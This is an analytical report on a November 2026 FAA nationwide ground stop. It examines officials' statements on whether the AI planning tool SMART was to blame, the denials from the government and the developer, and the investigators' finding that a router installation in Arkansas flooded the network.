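On November 13, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that the government was looking into SMART. He never said that the tool had caused the ground stop, and by late that evening he reported no evidence that it had. Over the next five days he discussed the outages on three television programs and before Congress, and one of the television interviews gave many people the impression that he blamed AI.

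### "We're looking at that"

Mullin first took questions outside the White House on Friday, while departures were still on hold. He said that the problem appeared to be a telecommunications outage, that there was no sign of a cyberattack, and that "everybody's safe". When a reporter pointed out that the FAA had recently expanded SMART, Mullin replied on live television, "We're looking at that." He added that his department was working "with our counterparts throughout all agencies", Tangermann reported.

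Mullin's remark shows that the suspicion had reached the government, but he gave no sign that anyone there had found grounds for it. An official who hears about a possible cause during an emergency is unlikely to reply that nobody is checking it. The iHeart radio station 1490 WMRN, relying on the technology site GeekWire, made the check sound more formal by reporting that the department was investigating a possible link through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

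A second remark, probably from the same exchange, got more attention at first. When a reporter asked whether a problem with artificial intelligence could be responsible, Mullin interrupted, "We call it SI around here, remember? SI." SI stands for "super intelligence". Raw Story's *‘Are you serious?’* (2026), which collected the angry responses, reports that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Malcolm Kenyatta, a vice chair of the Democratic National Committee, wished the administration had "one person with just regular intelligence". Most of the critics Raw Story quoted were Democrats or worked for progressive groups, and they mainly objected to Mullin correcting a reporter's vocabulary during an emergency.

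The new term also made Mullin harder to understand. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and nobody has described SMART that way. Someone who had not heard of the president's order could easily have thought he meant such a system rather than route-planning software.

### The briefing with Duffy

Reports that Mullin had left open AI as a possible cause came from his remarks on CNN that evening. Loving (2026) published the story, *Homeland Secretary Assures FAA Crisis Is ‘Not Another 9/11’*, at 7:55 p.m. Eastern time, 20 minutes before the FAA lifted the stop. Mullin rejected the comparison with the September 11 attacks, saying "that is not the case". The rest of the headline, "Won't Rule Out AI Mishap or Cyber Attack", is Loving's summary of his position rather than a quotation.

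Mullin and Transportation Secretary Duffy also briefed reporters together at the White House on Friday night. Ryan reported that Mullin said investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI-related interference and were still investigating. It is less certain whether he explicitly said he could not rule anything out, though an open investigation implies it. Duffy went much further and said that SMART could not have been involved.

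Mullin also offered his own explanation, saying that the FAA had been "putting patches into the system" and that the new equipment and technology "was overwhelming the older system". Raw Story's *'Wasn't supposed to tell the truth'* (2026) reported that as he said this, Duffy abruptly became alert and "appeared to nudge him", then grimaced and shook his head. The article's headline tied the gesture to "cover-up questions", and its text linked Mullin's remark to speculation about SMART. It also reported that ASI had given $12,500 in March to the congressional campaign of Duffy's son-in-law, Michael Alfonso.

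Raw Story wrote only that Duffy "appeared to" nudge Mullin, and even if he did, the video can't show why. Mullin's words about patches and new equipment seem to have prompted the gesture. He did not mention AI in them, although a listener thinking of SMART could have taken the vague phrase "new technology" to mean AI.

Duffy could have winced simply because a colleague was undermining his argument on camera. Duffy was telling reporters that the recently installed digital equipment had kept working while the old analog systems failed, and his colleague blamed new equipment for overwhelming the old. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release about the briefing, paired Duffy's account with a call for "Full Modernization Funding".

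On Saturday, Duffy said that a contractor updating a router at a remote site had made the network unstable, so any attempt he made to keep the role of new equipment quiet lasted no more than a day. On Friday night, Mullin had come closer than Duffy to the explanation the government soon adopted, that a recent change to the network set off the failure.

### "Won't rule out" and "no indication"

In *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, Ortutay and Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Mullin said on Friday there was no indication of a link to SMART. Loving had reported that Mullin would not rule out an AI mishap. Both reports can be accurate despite seeming to contradict each other.

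Mullin said there was no evidence that SMART caused the ground stop, but he did not rule it out. He was in no position to do so on Friday night, when the inquiry was only a few hours old. Ortutay and Funk reported the lack of evidence, and Loving reported that SMART had not been ruled out. A reader who saw only Loving's headline would have thought officials suspected the tool, while one who saw only the AP story might have thought they had cleared it on Friday.

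How much "no evidence" is worth depends on how hard someone has looked. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a person started with a 20% suspicion of SMART. A quick first check would catch a fault in the tool, if there was one, only one time in ten. If that check finds nothing, the suspicion barely falls:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18, or about 18%

A thorough check that would catch nine faults out of ten is a different matter. If it also finds nothing, little suspicion remains:

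(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

An official could truthfully report "no evidence" after either check. Mullin's statement on Friday night probably followed something closer to the first, because technicians were still working out what had gone wrong. On Saturday, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford similarly said that the agency saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". His statement deserves somewhat more weight because it came after another night of work.

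### "Possibly", with 98% certainty

On November 15, Peter Doocy, host of the Fox News program *Sunday Briefing*, asked Mullin whether a foreign government or a hacker could have deliberately flooded the routers with data. "I don't believe in coincidences until I'm proven wrong," Mullin said, adding that he was now being proved wrong. He then asked himself whether sabotage was a possibility, answered "Possibly," and a moment later said it had not happened. He attributed the failure, "with 98 percent certainty," to "a 50-year-old system that we're trying to operate in today's world."

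Francis (2026), in *Trump Goon Serves Up Dizzying Word Salad on Flight Chaos*, presented this as incoherent. Mullin's delivery was confusing, but his position is easy enough to follow. He thought sabotage was conceivable but very unlikely, and he had taken a similar view of SMART on Friday. His remark about coincidences didn't help his case, since Doocy pointed out that Mullin had said on Friday night that the FAA and Microsoft failures were unrelated.

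On Sunday, Mullin put his confidence that old equipment was to blame at 98%. On Tuesday and Wednesday, he used the same figure for his confidence that nobody had attacked the systems. He did not explain how he arrived at it, and it reads more like a way of saying "almost sure" than an estimate. He was not giving the odds on SMART in any of these statements, so the remaining 2% can't be taken as the chance that AI caused the ground stop.

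### The Hannity interview

Mullin made his most widely quoted comments on Sean Hannity's Fox News program on Monday, November 16, after several large banks and United Airlines had also had computer trouble. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, Hannity asked whether people were right to be "suspicious" of AI after the ground stop and the other outages.

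Mullin began by saying that he had asked CISA, which is part of his department, whether a cyberattack connected the outages. CISA told him that it saw no evidence of one and that the incidents appeared to be unrelated. *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026) included this part of his answer, which many other accounts left out.

He then cited a second source, "one guy in the tech industry", who had asked not to be named. Mullin said only that "it's not Elon", meaning Elon Musk. By Mullin's account, he asked the man what could be causing the outages, and the man blamed "the SI" and said existing programs were not built to run at its speed. Few people outside the administration say "SI", so the contact could well have said "AI".

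Mullin then described programs that write code and, once an organization installs them, begin to find and repair faults by themselves. He compared this to a change order on a house, which is a revision to the plans after building has started. "When you change one thing on a house, everything else starts changing," he said, and called it a ripple effect. A repair in one part of a system can break another part that relied on the old behavior. If the program then repairs that part too, it can cause more faults elsewhere.

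"That kind of makes sense to me," Mullin concluded. He offered no inspection, company report or other evidence for the theory, and he did not name a system in which it had happened. The theory is not absurd, since changes to code can have unexpected effects and AI now writes much of it. But the contact was an outsider who was guessing, and Mullin repeated the guess to a national audience right after reporting that his own experts saw no connection between the incidents.

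Many reports then left out the contact. Fortune's description of *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented "I believe that it's the SI" as Mullin's own statement, as did *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* (Stan, 2026). *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, by Edwards, credited the theory to a technology expert in its text but to the whole department in its headline. Mullin was partly to blame, because he had endorsed the idea on air. But his comment that it "makes sense to me" was not a finding by his department, much less an admission by the White House.

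### A different theory from a fault in SMART

The contact's theory was about something other than SMART, since nothing in the FAA's public description of the tool involves writing code or repairing other systems. The interview was easy to mistake for a second, stronger accusation against SMART because it came three days after the remark "We're looking at that".

The two theories would also require different evidence. If SMART had been at fault, investigators would look for a path from that program, which was expanded on a known date, into the FAA's communications network. To confirm the contact's theory, they would need records showing that some AI coding program had made an automated repair shortly before each failure. That program could be running at a bank unconnected to air traffic. Evidence for either theory would do little to support the other, so a person could reject the suspicion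 of SMART and still think that AI-written code caused some of that week's outages.

On CNBC the next day, Tuesday, November 17, Mullin himself separated the ground stop from the theory. The anchor Joe Kernen asked whether officials knew that none of the failures was a cyberattack, or whether it was all "just some weird server in Arkansas". Mullin said there was no cyber threat. Kernen's co-anchor, Becky Quick, objected that officials had only said they saw no signs of an attack, the same distinction that had divided Friday's reports about SMART. Mullin conceded that "nothing's 100 percent" before giving his 98%.

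Mullin said he wanted to be "very clear" about the FAA. Its problem, he said, came from "50-year-old equipment with copper wire, that should be fiber", and was a "completely separate issue" from the trouble at other companies. He then returned to his contact, whom he now described as the owner of a leading technology business. *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages* (Rosciglione, 2026) quoted these comments at length, but its headline did little to convey the correction.

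Mullin's explanation also changed overnight. On Monday he emphasized repairs whose effects spread through a system, while on Tuesday he said that today's computers can't keep up with the programs people are putting on them. The second explanation could apply to any demanding software, with or without AI. He concluded from it that companies should warn customers before a scheduled upgrade.

The Hannity interview is poor evidence that Mullin blamed AI for the ground stop. In his more specific statement on Tuesday, he blamed old equipment. Viewers on Monday night could still reasonably have thought he meant all the failures Hannity asked about, because the question included the FAA failure and Mullin did not exclude it in his answer.

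### What his department was doing

FAA technicians were tracing the fault, and Mullin's department joined the inquiry mainly because of fears of an attack. On Sunday he said his job was to use all 22 of the department's components to make sure there was no foul play and, if there was, to tell the public who was responsible.

The most important component was CISA, which works with industry to protect computer networks, power and water supplies and election systems. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, an Associated Press report, noted that the agency had lost staff in the previous year's cuts and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025. Its quick reassurances therefore call for some caution, although other parts of the government reached the same view.

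CISA is also the agency that was reportedly checking SMART. The answer Mullin passed on to Hannity covered cyberattacks and links between the incidents, which was not quite what the reporter had asked about on Friday. SMART could in principle have failed by accident, without an attacker or any connection to the banks. Mullin addressed the question more directly at the White House briefing, where he reported no AI-related interference, but he said this within hours of saying that his department was looking into it.

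Mullin testified before the House Homeland Security Committee on Wednesday, November 18, alongside Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. All three said the outages were unrelated and not caused by an attack. Mullin told the committee he was "98% confident" that the episodes had "nothing to do with our adversaries hacking". He also rejected the complaint that the administration had not given clear answers, and called it "a great success" that more than 4,000 planes had landed without an incident. Duffy had said that more than 3,500 planes were in the air.

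### How people reacted

The Hannity interview drew criticism within hours. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote, "How about we get some facts before just saying stuff?" He listed AI as a possible cause alongside ordinary software bugs and old equipment, but objected that Mullin had no basis for choosing among them. Brian Stelter of CNN and the podcaster Jon Favreau also objected to a cabinet secretary broadcasting an anonymous guess. The data analyst Nate Silver asked what the government was doing about the problem if it thought AI was behind all the outages. Silver was treating Mullin as speaking for the government, as many headlines had.

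Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, also criticized Mullin. On Tuesday she said that he seemed to be speaking honestly, but she doubted that he should have shared such a thinly sourced explanation on cable news, and said she had "zero faith" in him. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that officials had no reason to think any of the incidents were related.

Some colleagues also criticized Mullin anonymously. After Friday's briefing, an administration insider called him and Duffy "dumb and dumber", according to Raw Story's *White House agony over 'dumb and dumber' press conference* (2026). Stan cited a report by the news site Semafor that people inside the administration were quietly criticizing Mullin's comments about AI and his trip on a government plane to a college football game in Louisiana on Saturday, while thousands of travelers were stranded. Mullin told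 the committee that he had planned the trip for weeks, had paid for it, and thought canceling might suggest he was afraid to fly.

By the end of the month, White House Chief of Staff Stephen Miller had reportedly told Rubio and Clayton to take over explaining the outages to the public. On December 1, Neal (2026) wrote in *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos* that the network contractor's finding of incompatible routers had undermined Mullin's theory and dealt him "another blow." That is a little unfair, since Mullin had told CNBC two weeks earlier that the theory did not apply to the FAA.

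## On what grounds did the government and the developer deny a link?

Air Space Intelligence (ASI), which makes SMART, denied any link about two hours after the trouble began. Transportation Secretary Duffy did the same at the White House briefing that evening, and the FAA followed over the weekend. Nobody had publicly located the fault on Friday, so that day's denials were based on what SMART is designed to do. Later denials could also draw on early findings about the network.

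### What ASI denied

ASI posted its denial on X while departures were still on hold. Tangermann quoted the company as writing that the stop was "not based on or a result of" SMART, "any product of ASI or our integration with FAA and ATC" (air traffic control). ASI published the post at about 5:34 p.m. Eastern time, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number.

The phrase "any product" extends the denial beyond SMART to Flyways, the older tool that ASI sells to airlines, and to any early work on FMDS, the command center software in the same contract. "Our integration" presumably means the connections through which ASI's software exchanges data with government systems. That part of the denial matters most, because connecting a planning tool can disrupt other systems even when the tool gives good advice.

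ASI's words "not based on" may also be a denial that the FAA halted departures on SMART's recommendation. Someone might have suspected this because the tool can advise on ground stops. The FAA later wrote that it had acted "out of an abundance of caution" after a technical problem, which is consistent with that denial.

ASI gave no reasons and did not suggest another cause. Blake (2026) wrote in *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* that both Duffy and ASI attributed the outage to overloaded switches, but ASI's statement does not mention switches. Two hours was probably long enough for ASI to check its own systems, for instance whether it had changed any software that day or was sending unusual amounts of data, but the statement does not say whether anyone did. ASI also had no obvious way to inspect the FAA telecommunications network, and its own records could not have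 shown how the equipment there was behaving.

Officials did not know the cause either. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a live tracker of whether SMART was responsible, listed no root cause when it was updated at 5:37 p.m., three minutes after ASI's post. It quoted Homeland Security Secretary Mullin as answering "No" when asked whether officials knew the cause. A congressional official had told The New York Times that the National Security Council and the Pentagon also considered it unclear. By then the FAA was blaming a "temporary telecommunications outage", which identifies the kind of system that failed but not why.

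The symptoms gave ASI a sensible reason to think its tool was not involved, though they did not establish the cause. In a recording that America 2.0 cited, a controller warned pilots near Chicago that approach control could provide no service. The controller had lost "all of the frequencies" and the automation for handing flights over. Those are radio and flight data functions, whereas SMART plans traffic.

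### "No possible way"

When asked about SMART at his briefing with Mullin, Duffy said, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened." According to *Duffy And Mullin's FAA Ground Stop Press Conference* (Schlappig, 2026), the briefing began at around 8 p.m. and the two men spoke for about ten minutes before taking questions, so Duffy probably made this denial within minutes of the FAA lifting the stop at 8:15. Ryan's headline attributed the denial to the FAA, but the quote in the story is from Duffy.

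His reasons were that SMART only makes recommendations and that it is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to see and direct aircraft.

SMART's advisory role is a good answer to the fear that an AI model would give a controller disastrous instructions, because specialists review its recommendations and controllers can decline them.

But human review of SMART's routes does not address a suspicion about the network. If SMART's software had somehow overloaded a router, a person's ability to refuse a bad route would not have prevented it, because nobody approves each piece of data that a computer sends.

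SMART's lack of a connection to STARS or ERAM is more relevant, because the Chicago controller had lost automated handoffs, which depend on those systems. If SMART has no connection to them, it could not have corrupted a controller's display directly. But officials at the same briefing blamed overloaded switches and routers in the telecommunications network. A fault there can deprive STARS and ERAM of good data without damaging either system. To rule out SMART completely, Duffy also needed to show that it could not disturb the network, and neither of his two reasons did.

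America 2.0 had identified the same gap before he spoke. It said the case against SMART would be stronger with evidence that the tool's cloud connection used the same network or vendor link as the failed communications, and that the rollout had changed that link. It said the same of evidence that new code or settings had reached the centers' systems on or just before November 13.

Duffy's reasons therefore could not support a claim as strong as "no possible way." He may have heard more from the FAA's engineers than he told reporters, but he did not cite an inspection of the network, and Mullin said the investigation was still open.

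Still, an argument from design can be good. A mechanic can rule out a car's radio as the cause of a flat tire without examining the radio. But the argument is only as reliable as the description of the design. Duffy's description had some support, because the FAA had called SMART a planning tool that "works alongside existing FAA systems" in a fact sheet published before the dispute. He therefore did not invent its advisory role to deflect blame. However, "alongside" is vague about what data passes between the systems, and over which lines.

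CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage. This was a better argument against a link because it pointed to a specific change other than SMART. Duffy instead blamed old analog equipment, which explains where the network was weak but not why it failed that afternoon.

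### The FAA's own words

On Friday afternoon the FAA wrote only that communication issues were affecting several centers and that its technicians were investigating. Administrator Bryan Bedford's "zero evidence" statement on Saturday was broader than Duffy's denial because it covered "anything AI-related", which would include an AI coding program used by a contractor. It was also more cautious, because Bedford described the evidence so far, while Duffy had declared a link impossible.

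*FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reported on Saturday that initial investigations pointed to L3Harris updating old technology at a remote location. The finding was preliminary, but officials could now point to a likely cause other than SMART, which Duffy had not done on Friday night.

On Monday, November 16, news outlets carried the FAA's direct denial that SMART had caused the ground stop. WGAU's *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* (2026) also reported a newer explanation from Duffy, that a project to replace outdated copper wire had sent too much data and overwhelmed the network. However, the story misreported an earlier denial. It said Mullin had stated on Friday that communications issues did not cause the grounding. According to Ortutay and Funk, whose report the story drew on,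 he said there was no indication that SMART was linked to those issues. Officials had blamed communications issues from the beginning.

News Made Clear's *FAA says SMART AI system did not cause US flight ground stop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the FAA's reasons that day, though it calls for some caution because the site uses AI to research and write its articles. According to the article, the FAA said that the fault involved an older telecommunications network, which became unstable when data flooded it, and that SMART does not feed information into the air traffic control system. Investigators had two possible sources for the excess data: a radar site in Texas, and a radio site in Arkansas where L3Harris had been installing a new router.

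If News Made Clear has the wording right, the FAA's claim about SMART was more careful than Duffy's. The agency reportedly said that SMART feeds nothing into air traffic control, but data could still flow the other way. Some of the tool's flight paths and traffic counts presumably originate in the FAA's own systems. The statement does not cover how SMART's 200 data streams reach it, or whether any of them pass through the equipment that failed.

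Monday's denial was nevertheless better supported than Friday's. Investigators had not settled on one of the two candidate sites, but both handled radar or radio signals, and a contractor had been changing equipment at one of them on the day of the ground stop. The root cause was still undetermined, and Bedford did not give Congress a detailed explanation until December 1.

### What each of them had to protect

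ASI had more than 11 years left on an $875 million contract. If its software had caused the ground stop, the FAA might have reconsidered the contract, and the airlines and military customers that use its other products would have had reason to worry.

Duffy and Bedford had reputations at stake. They had unveiled SMART together in September, in an announcement that called it a "cutting-edge tool". The FAA had then expanded it nationwide less than a month after House Democrats asked for an audit. A failure within three days of the national launch would have seemed to justify the Democrats' concerns.

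The department was also asking for far more money than SMART cost. Days before the ground stop, the administration was seeking $30 billion to upgrade air traffic control, according to NPR. By Friday night's briefing, the request had risen to $50 billion. The $20 billion increase alone is about 23 times the value of ASI's contract. Schlappig, a travel blogger, thought the briefing resembled a "shakedown". President Trump first commented publicly on the ground stop that Sunday and used his comments to press Congress for money, according to Scripps News' *Trump breaks silence on nationwide ground stop, demands more money from Congress* (2026).

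Old equipment was the explanation that best supported that request. If the newest software had caused the failure, lawmakers would have asked why they should give billions more to the people who had just installed it. In *Grounded by Hubris*, an opinion piece published the day after the stop, Willis (2026) found this suspicious. He interpreted Mullin's remark about new technology overwhelming the old system as an accidental admission that SMART was involved, though the remark fits a new router at least as well.

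At the hearing on December 1, Representative Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, asked Bedford why the request had grown by $20 billion in five days. "Well, that's above my pay grade, sir," Bedford replied. García was probably counting to November 16, when the request was widely reported, because Duffy had already used the higher figure on the night of the stop. Members of both parties wanted an itemized account, and some noted that billions from the earlier $12.5 billion were still unspent. Bedford answered that about $3.5 billion of that money was set aside for later expenses, such as buildings for the new equipment. He called another $10 billion urgent, for items including a new software platform that he said could prevent similar outages.

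None of this shows that the denials were false. The administration was asking for $30 billion to replace old equipment before anything failed, so it did not invent that argument to protect SMART, although it did have a convenient explanation ready. Duffy's Saturday account was also less flattering than Friday's, because it blamed a contractor that was carrying out the kind of modernization the department wanted Congress to fund. An official who cared only about the funding request would have kept blaming worn-out copper.

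ASI would have wanted to deny a link whether or not there was one, so its denial is weak evidence by itself, but ASI and the FAA also know better than any outsider what SMART is connected to. L3Harris's account is one check on their statements, because L3Harris runs the network that failed and had more reason than anyone to blame another company's software. According to NPR, L3Harris instead attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of network routers, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fiber.

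## What did investigators find?

The FAA traced the failure to new network equipment at two remote sites. The more important one was a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where an L3Harris technician was working on the afternoon of November 13. A flood of connection messages from the sites destabilized older equipment across the FAA telecommunications network. The officials and companies involved disagree about why this happened, and by early December the FAA had not issued a final finding on the root cause.

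### Why the FAA is replacing copper lines

Engineers designed much of the network around copper telephone lines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) that some of the wires date from the 1960s. L3Harris calls the copper lines "increasingly unsupportable". Fiber-optic cable carries data as pulses of light, so it has far more capacity than copper and does not pick up electrical interference.

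Bedford told a House subcommittee on December 1 that the FAA had completed 3,700 conversions from copper to fiber and had 1,500 to go (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). That is about 71% of the total, which matches L3Harris's earlier statement that it had finished more than 70%. Bedford has also said the FAA spends a billion dollars a year keeping its 1980s network running.

A new line helps only if the radio or radar can send data over it, and many of the FAA's sites still rely on time-division multiplexing (TDM) equipment, which gives each connection a fixed time slot on a shared line. The T1, a common American line of this type, has 24 slots and cycles through them 8,000 times a second. If a controller's radio channel has slot 7, it gets that slot in every cycle, and the slot is sent empty when nobody is talking. This wastes capacity, but the voice arrives at a steady pace.

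Modern networks split data into packets instead. Each packet carries an address, which routers read to send the packet along whichever path is available. Because no connection needs a reserved slot, the same line can serve many more connections. But packets can arrive unevenly or out of order, and equipment built for slot 7 cannot use them.

A circuit-to-packet device connects the two systems by putting data from the old circuit into packets and sending them over the modern network. A matching device at the other end puts the packets back in order and holds the data briefly so that it comes out at the steady pace the old equipment needs. This lets a radio site keep its radios and still move to a fiber line. Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the device to a translator.

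The device at El Dorado came from Juniper, which is owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Officials call it a router, but HPE rejects that label. The FAA had limited experience with the new equipment. According to a Senate Commerce Committee letter of November 16, cited in EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), L3Harris had installed 400 of the 3,648 planned routers, and only 69 were operational, less than 2% of the plan.

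### How a flood of messages spreads

Before two pieces of network equipment exchange data, they usually set up a connection. One sends a request, and the other checks it, sets aside capacity and replies. They then exchange short messages at regular intervals to confirm the connection still works. On a network of fixed circuits, new requests are rare, because engineers may set up a connection once and leave it in place for years.

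Rebecca Guy of the FAA told reporters on November 14 that two places had been sending "a thousand connections over every four to five seconds" the day before, which is 200 to 250 requests a second. A modern router could probably handle that easily, but the FAA says it destabilized the old TDM equipment.

The messages could overload the receiving equipment without filling the lines, because each request takes time to process. In a hypothetical case where an old unit can process 50 requests a second but receives 200, the backlog grows by 150 requests every second and reaches 9,000 after a minute.

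Meanwhile, the unit falls behind on its other work, including the routine messages that confirm its links. Equipment at the other end of a healthy link gets no answer, treats the link as dead and drops it. It then sends its own requests to reconnect, which adds to the flood. The trouble can thus spread to equipment with no direct link to the site where it began. A controller hundreds of miles away might hear static on a radio channel, regain the channel a minute later and then lose part of the radar picture.

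This is how such failures commonly develop, and it fits the intermittent gaps that controllers reported. The FAA has not published a message-by-message account, so the details on November 13 may have differed. On December 2, Duffy told senators that the El Dorado device had caused "a loop of data". In a loop, one piece of equipment passes a message to a second, which passes it to a third, which returns it to the first. Messages that should disappear on arrival keep circulating while new ones join them. That would help explain why the flood did not die down by itself.

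Backup lines gave less protection than they should have. Controllers had trouble on both their primary and backup lines at times, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A backup line helps if someone cuts the primary, but not if both run through the same overloaded equipment. Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, told Duffy at the December 2 hearing that aviation needs redundancy.

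### The installation at El Dorado

Bedford testified that an L3Harris technician first tried to install the new device at El Dorado on October 21 but failed. The technician returned on November 13 and had trouble again because the device could not configure itself properly on the network.

The reason, according to Bedford, was an undetected fault in the main fiber line. The technician did not know about the fault and "ultimately forced [the change] through," Bedford said. The change set off a cascade on a backup copper line and "essentially a firestorm" of messages, which made radar and radio unstable at the en route centers.

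"Forced it through" could mean, for example, overriding an error message or entering settings by hand after the automatic setup failed. It is also unclear how a bad fiber line could cause a flood on a copper one. The device may have connected over the fiber, lost the signal, switched to the copper backup, and then switched back when the fiber seemed to recover. Each switch would have produced a new batch of connection requests. Loops can also form at a site with two working lines, since a message can leave on one and return on the other. If that happened at El Dorado, Bedford's cascade and Duffy's loop could describe the same event.

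The failed attempt to install the device on October 21 caused no known disruption, so trying to install it was not enough to bring down the network. As far as the testimony shows, the difference on November 13 was that the technician completed the installation despite the problem. The comparison is imperfect, because the fiber line may have been in better condition in October. The failed installation was also a warning, and L3Harris had 23 days to test the line before the second attempt.

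According to *The Single Router in Southern Arkansas That Ground Air Travel*, a Wall Street Journal story (Tangel and FitzGerald, 2026), FAA staff first noticed static and interruptions at the Indianapolis center and started their search there, more than 500 miles from the source in El Dorado, Arkansas. The Air Current had reported that the trouble began at the Chicago center, which is also far from El Dorado. The two reports may differ because of who noticed the problem first.

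### Amarillo and the end of the flood

The search eventually led to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Technicians had installed a new router in Texas a few weeks earlier, which the Associated Press said "also acted up". The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites, according to the FAA's account as summarized in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

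The symptoms stopped after L3Harris blocked the two suspected sites. This is the strongest single piece of evidence about where the flood came from, but it does not show how much each site contributed, because both were blocked. The flood more likely started at El Dorado, since a technician was changing equipment there that afternoon.

The biggest gap in the public explanation is Amarillo's role. The news reports of Bedford's testimony describe a sequence of events only at El Dorado, and L3Harris's November 30 statement mentions neither site. The flood from Arkansas may have triggered the same behavior in the Texas device, or that device may have had a separate problem that made things worse. Tangel and FitzGerald wrote that network gear at the Arkansas site "and possibly the one in Texas" overloaded the system, so in the first days it was not certain that Amarillo had contributed at all.

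### The precautions

The FAA switched off the function that had produced the flood on the two original devices and on more than 60 other Juniper devices across its network, apparently because it thought the others could fail in the same way. By November 17 it had also stopped installing new ones, according to Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026). Duffy called the pause "prudent", though it means that sites waiting for the new equipment have to rely on the old for longer.

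L3Harris says it took "immediate measures" to prevent a repeat and asked a router manufacturer to change its software as a more permanent fix. It also promised to invest in better monitoring. Bedford said the FAA would watch its contractor more closely and was checking the network for other design problems.

Duffy assured senators that "this particular incident will not happen again". That is plausible, because engineers can switch off a harmful function before they fully understand why it went wrong. But his promise covered only that incident, and the FAA was still looking for other weaknesses that might let a problem at one site spread across the country.

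### Four accounts of the cause

L3Harris published its explanation on November 30, the night before Bedford testified. HPE responded the next day, and Duffy appeared before a Senate subcommittee on December 2. The table compares their explanations.

| | Main cause | Was the new Juniper device defective? | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible | Does not say | A recent switch from copper to fiber |
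| HPE | Gives no cause | No, it worked as configured | Does not say |
| Bedford | A bad installation and configuration, which exposed a design flaw | Does not blame the device itself | An undetected fault in the fiber line |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured the device wrongly | No | Poor monitoring by L3Harris and weak FAA oversight |

The sharpest disagreement is between L3Harris and HPE. L3Harris (2026) wrote that the incompatibility had escaped "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". It did not identify the two types of router or the manufacturer whose software needs changing. HPE says it is not that manufacturer. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, also told Burke's publication, CRN, that the Juniper product is not a router but "a simple bridge" between old circuits and modern networks.

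Burke concluded that L3Harris had directly contradicted Neri, but they may only be using different names for the same device. L3Harris would not tell CRN whether it counts the Juniper device as a router. If it does, the clash was probably between that device and one of the 20-year-old Cisco routers that the FAA is replacing. Cisco would then be the most likely supplier of the new software, which would fit HPE's denial. This is a guess by elimination, because L3Harris would not name the supplier and Cisco has repeatedly refused to comment.

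HPE's statement that the device "did not fail" is consistent with Bedford's "bad configuration" and with Duffy's testimony that the equipment was not defective, because a working device can still cause problems if it is configured incorrectly. L3Harris, which configured the device, mentioned neither the configuration nor the technician in its statement. It had good reason to prefer an explanation based on incompatible products, since its contract to upgrade the network is worth $1.7 billion and could grow to $3.5 billion.

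ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that Bedford emphasized the flawed fiber line while Duffy emphasized the misconfigured router. Both explanations can be true, because Bedford said the fiber fault kept the device from configuring properly. More importantly, Duffy blamed L3Harris, telling senators, "This was our vendor's error," while Bedford described a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time".

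Burke does not list the three elements in the quotations from the hearing. They may be the fiber fault, the forced installation and whatever weakness allowed messages from one site to overwhelm equipment elsewhere. If so, each was necessary. With a sound fiber line, the device would probably have configured normally. If the technician had given up, as he did in October, the flood of messages would not have started. On a better-protected network, the mistake might have affected one radio site in Arkansas instead of 17 en route centers. The question of a single root cause then has no simple answer, which may partly explain why the accounts differ.

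Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked Duffy why this installation caused so much trouble when 68 earlier ones had not. He attributed the trouble to how L3Harris had configured the device and how it shared data (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*). Bedford's account answers her question more fully, because a rare combination of faults can stay hidden through many successful installations.

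Sixty-eight is also too few to show that the equipment was safe. Suppose that one installation in 50 would cause a serious problem. The chance of 68 in a row without one is:

(49 ÷ 50)^68 ≈ 0.25, or about 25%

A clean record would therefore be unsurprising even at that rate, which would mean about 73 serious problems across all 3,648 planned routers. The record also may not have been entirely clean, because the router in Texas was installed before November 13 and so was probably one of the 68.

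The technician's actions at El Dorado alone do not explain why a device in Texas, installed weeks earlier, also sent out a flood. A design flaw, or an incompatibility that affects many sites, explains it better. On this point the evidence favors Bedford, and to some extent L3Harris, over Duffy's simpler account. But L3Harris's account leaves out the installation, which best explains why the failure began that afternoon.

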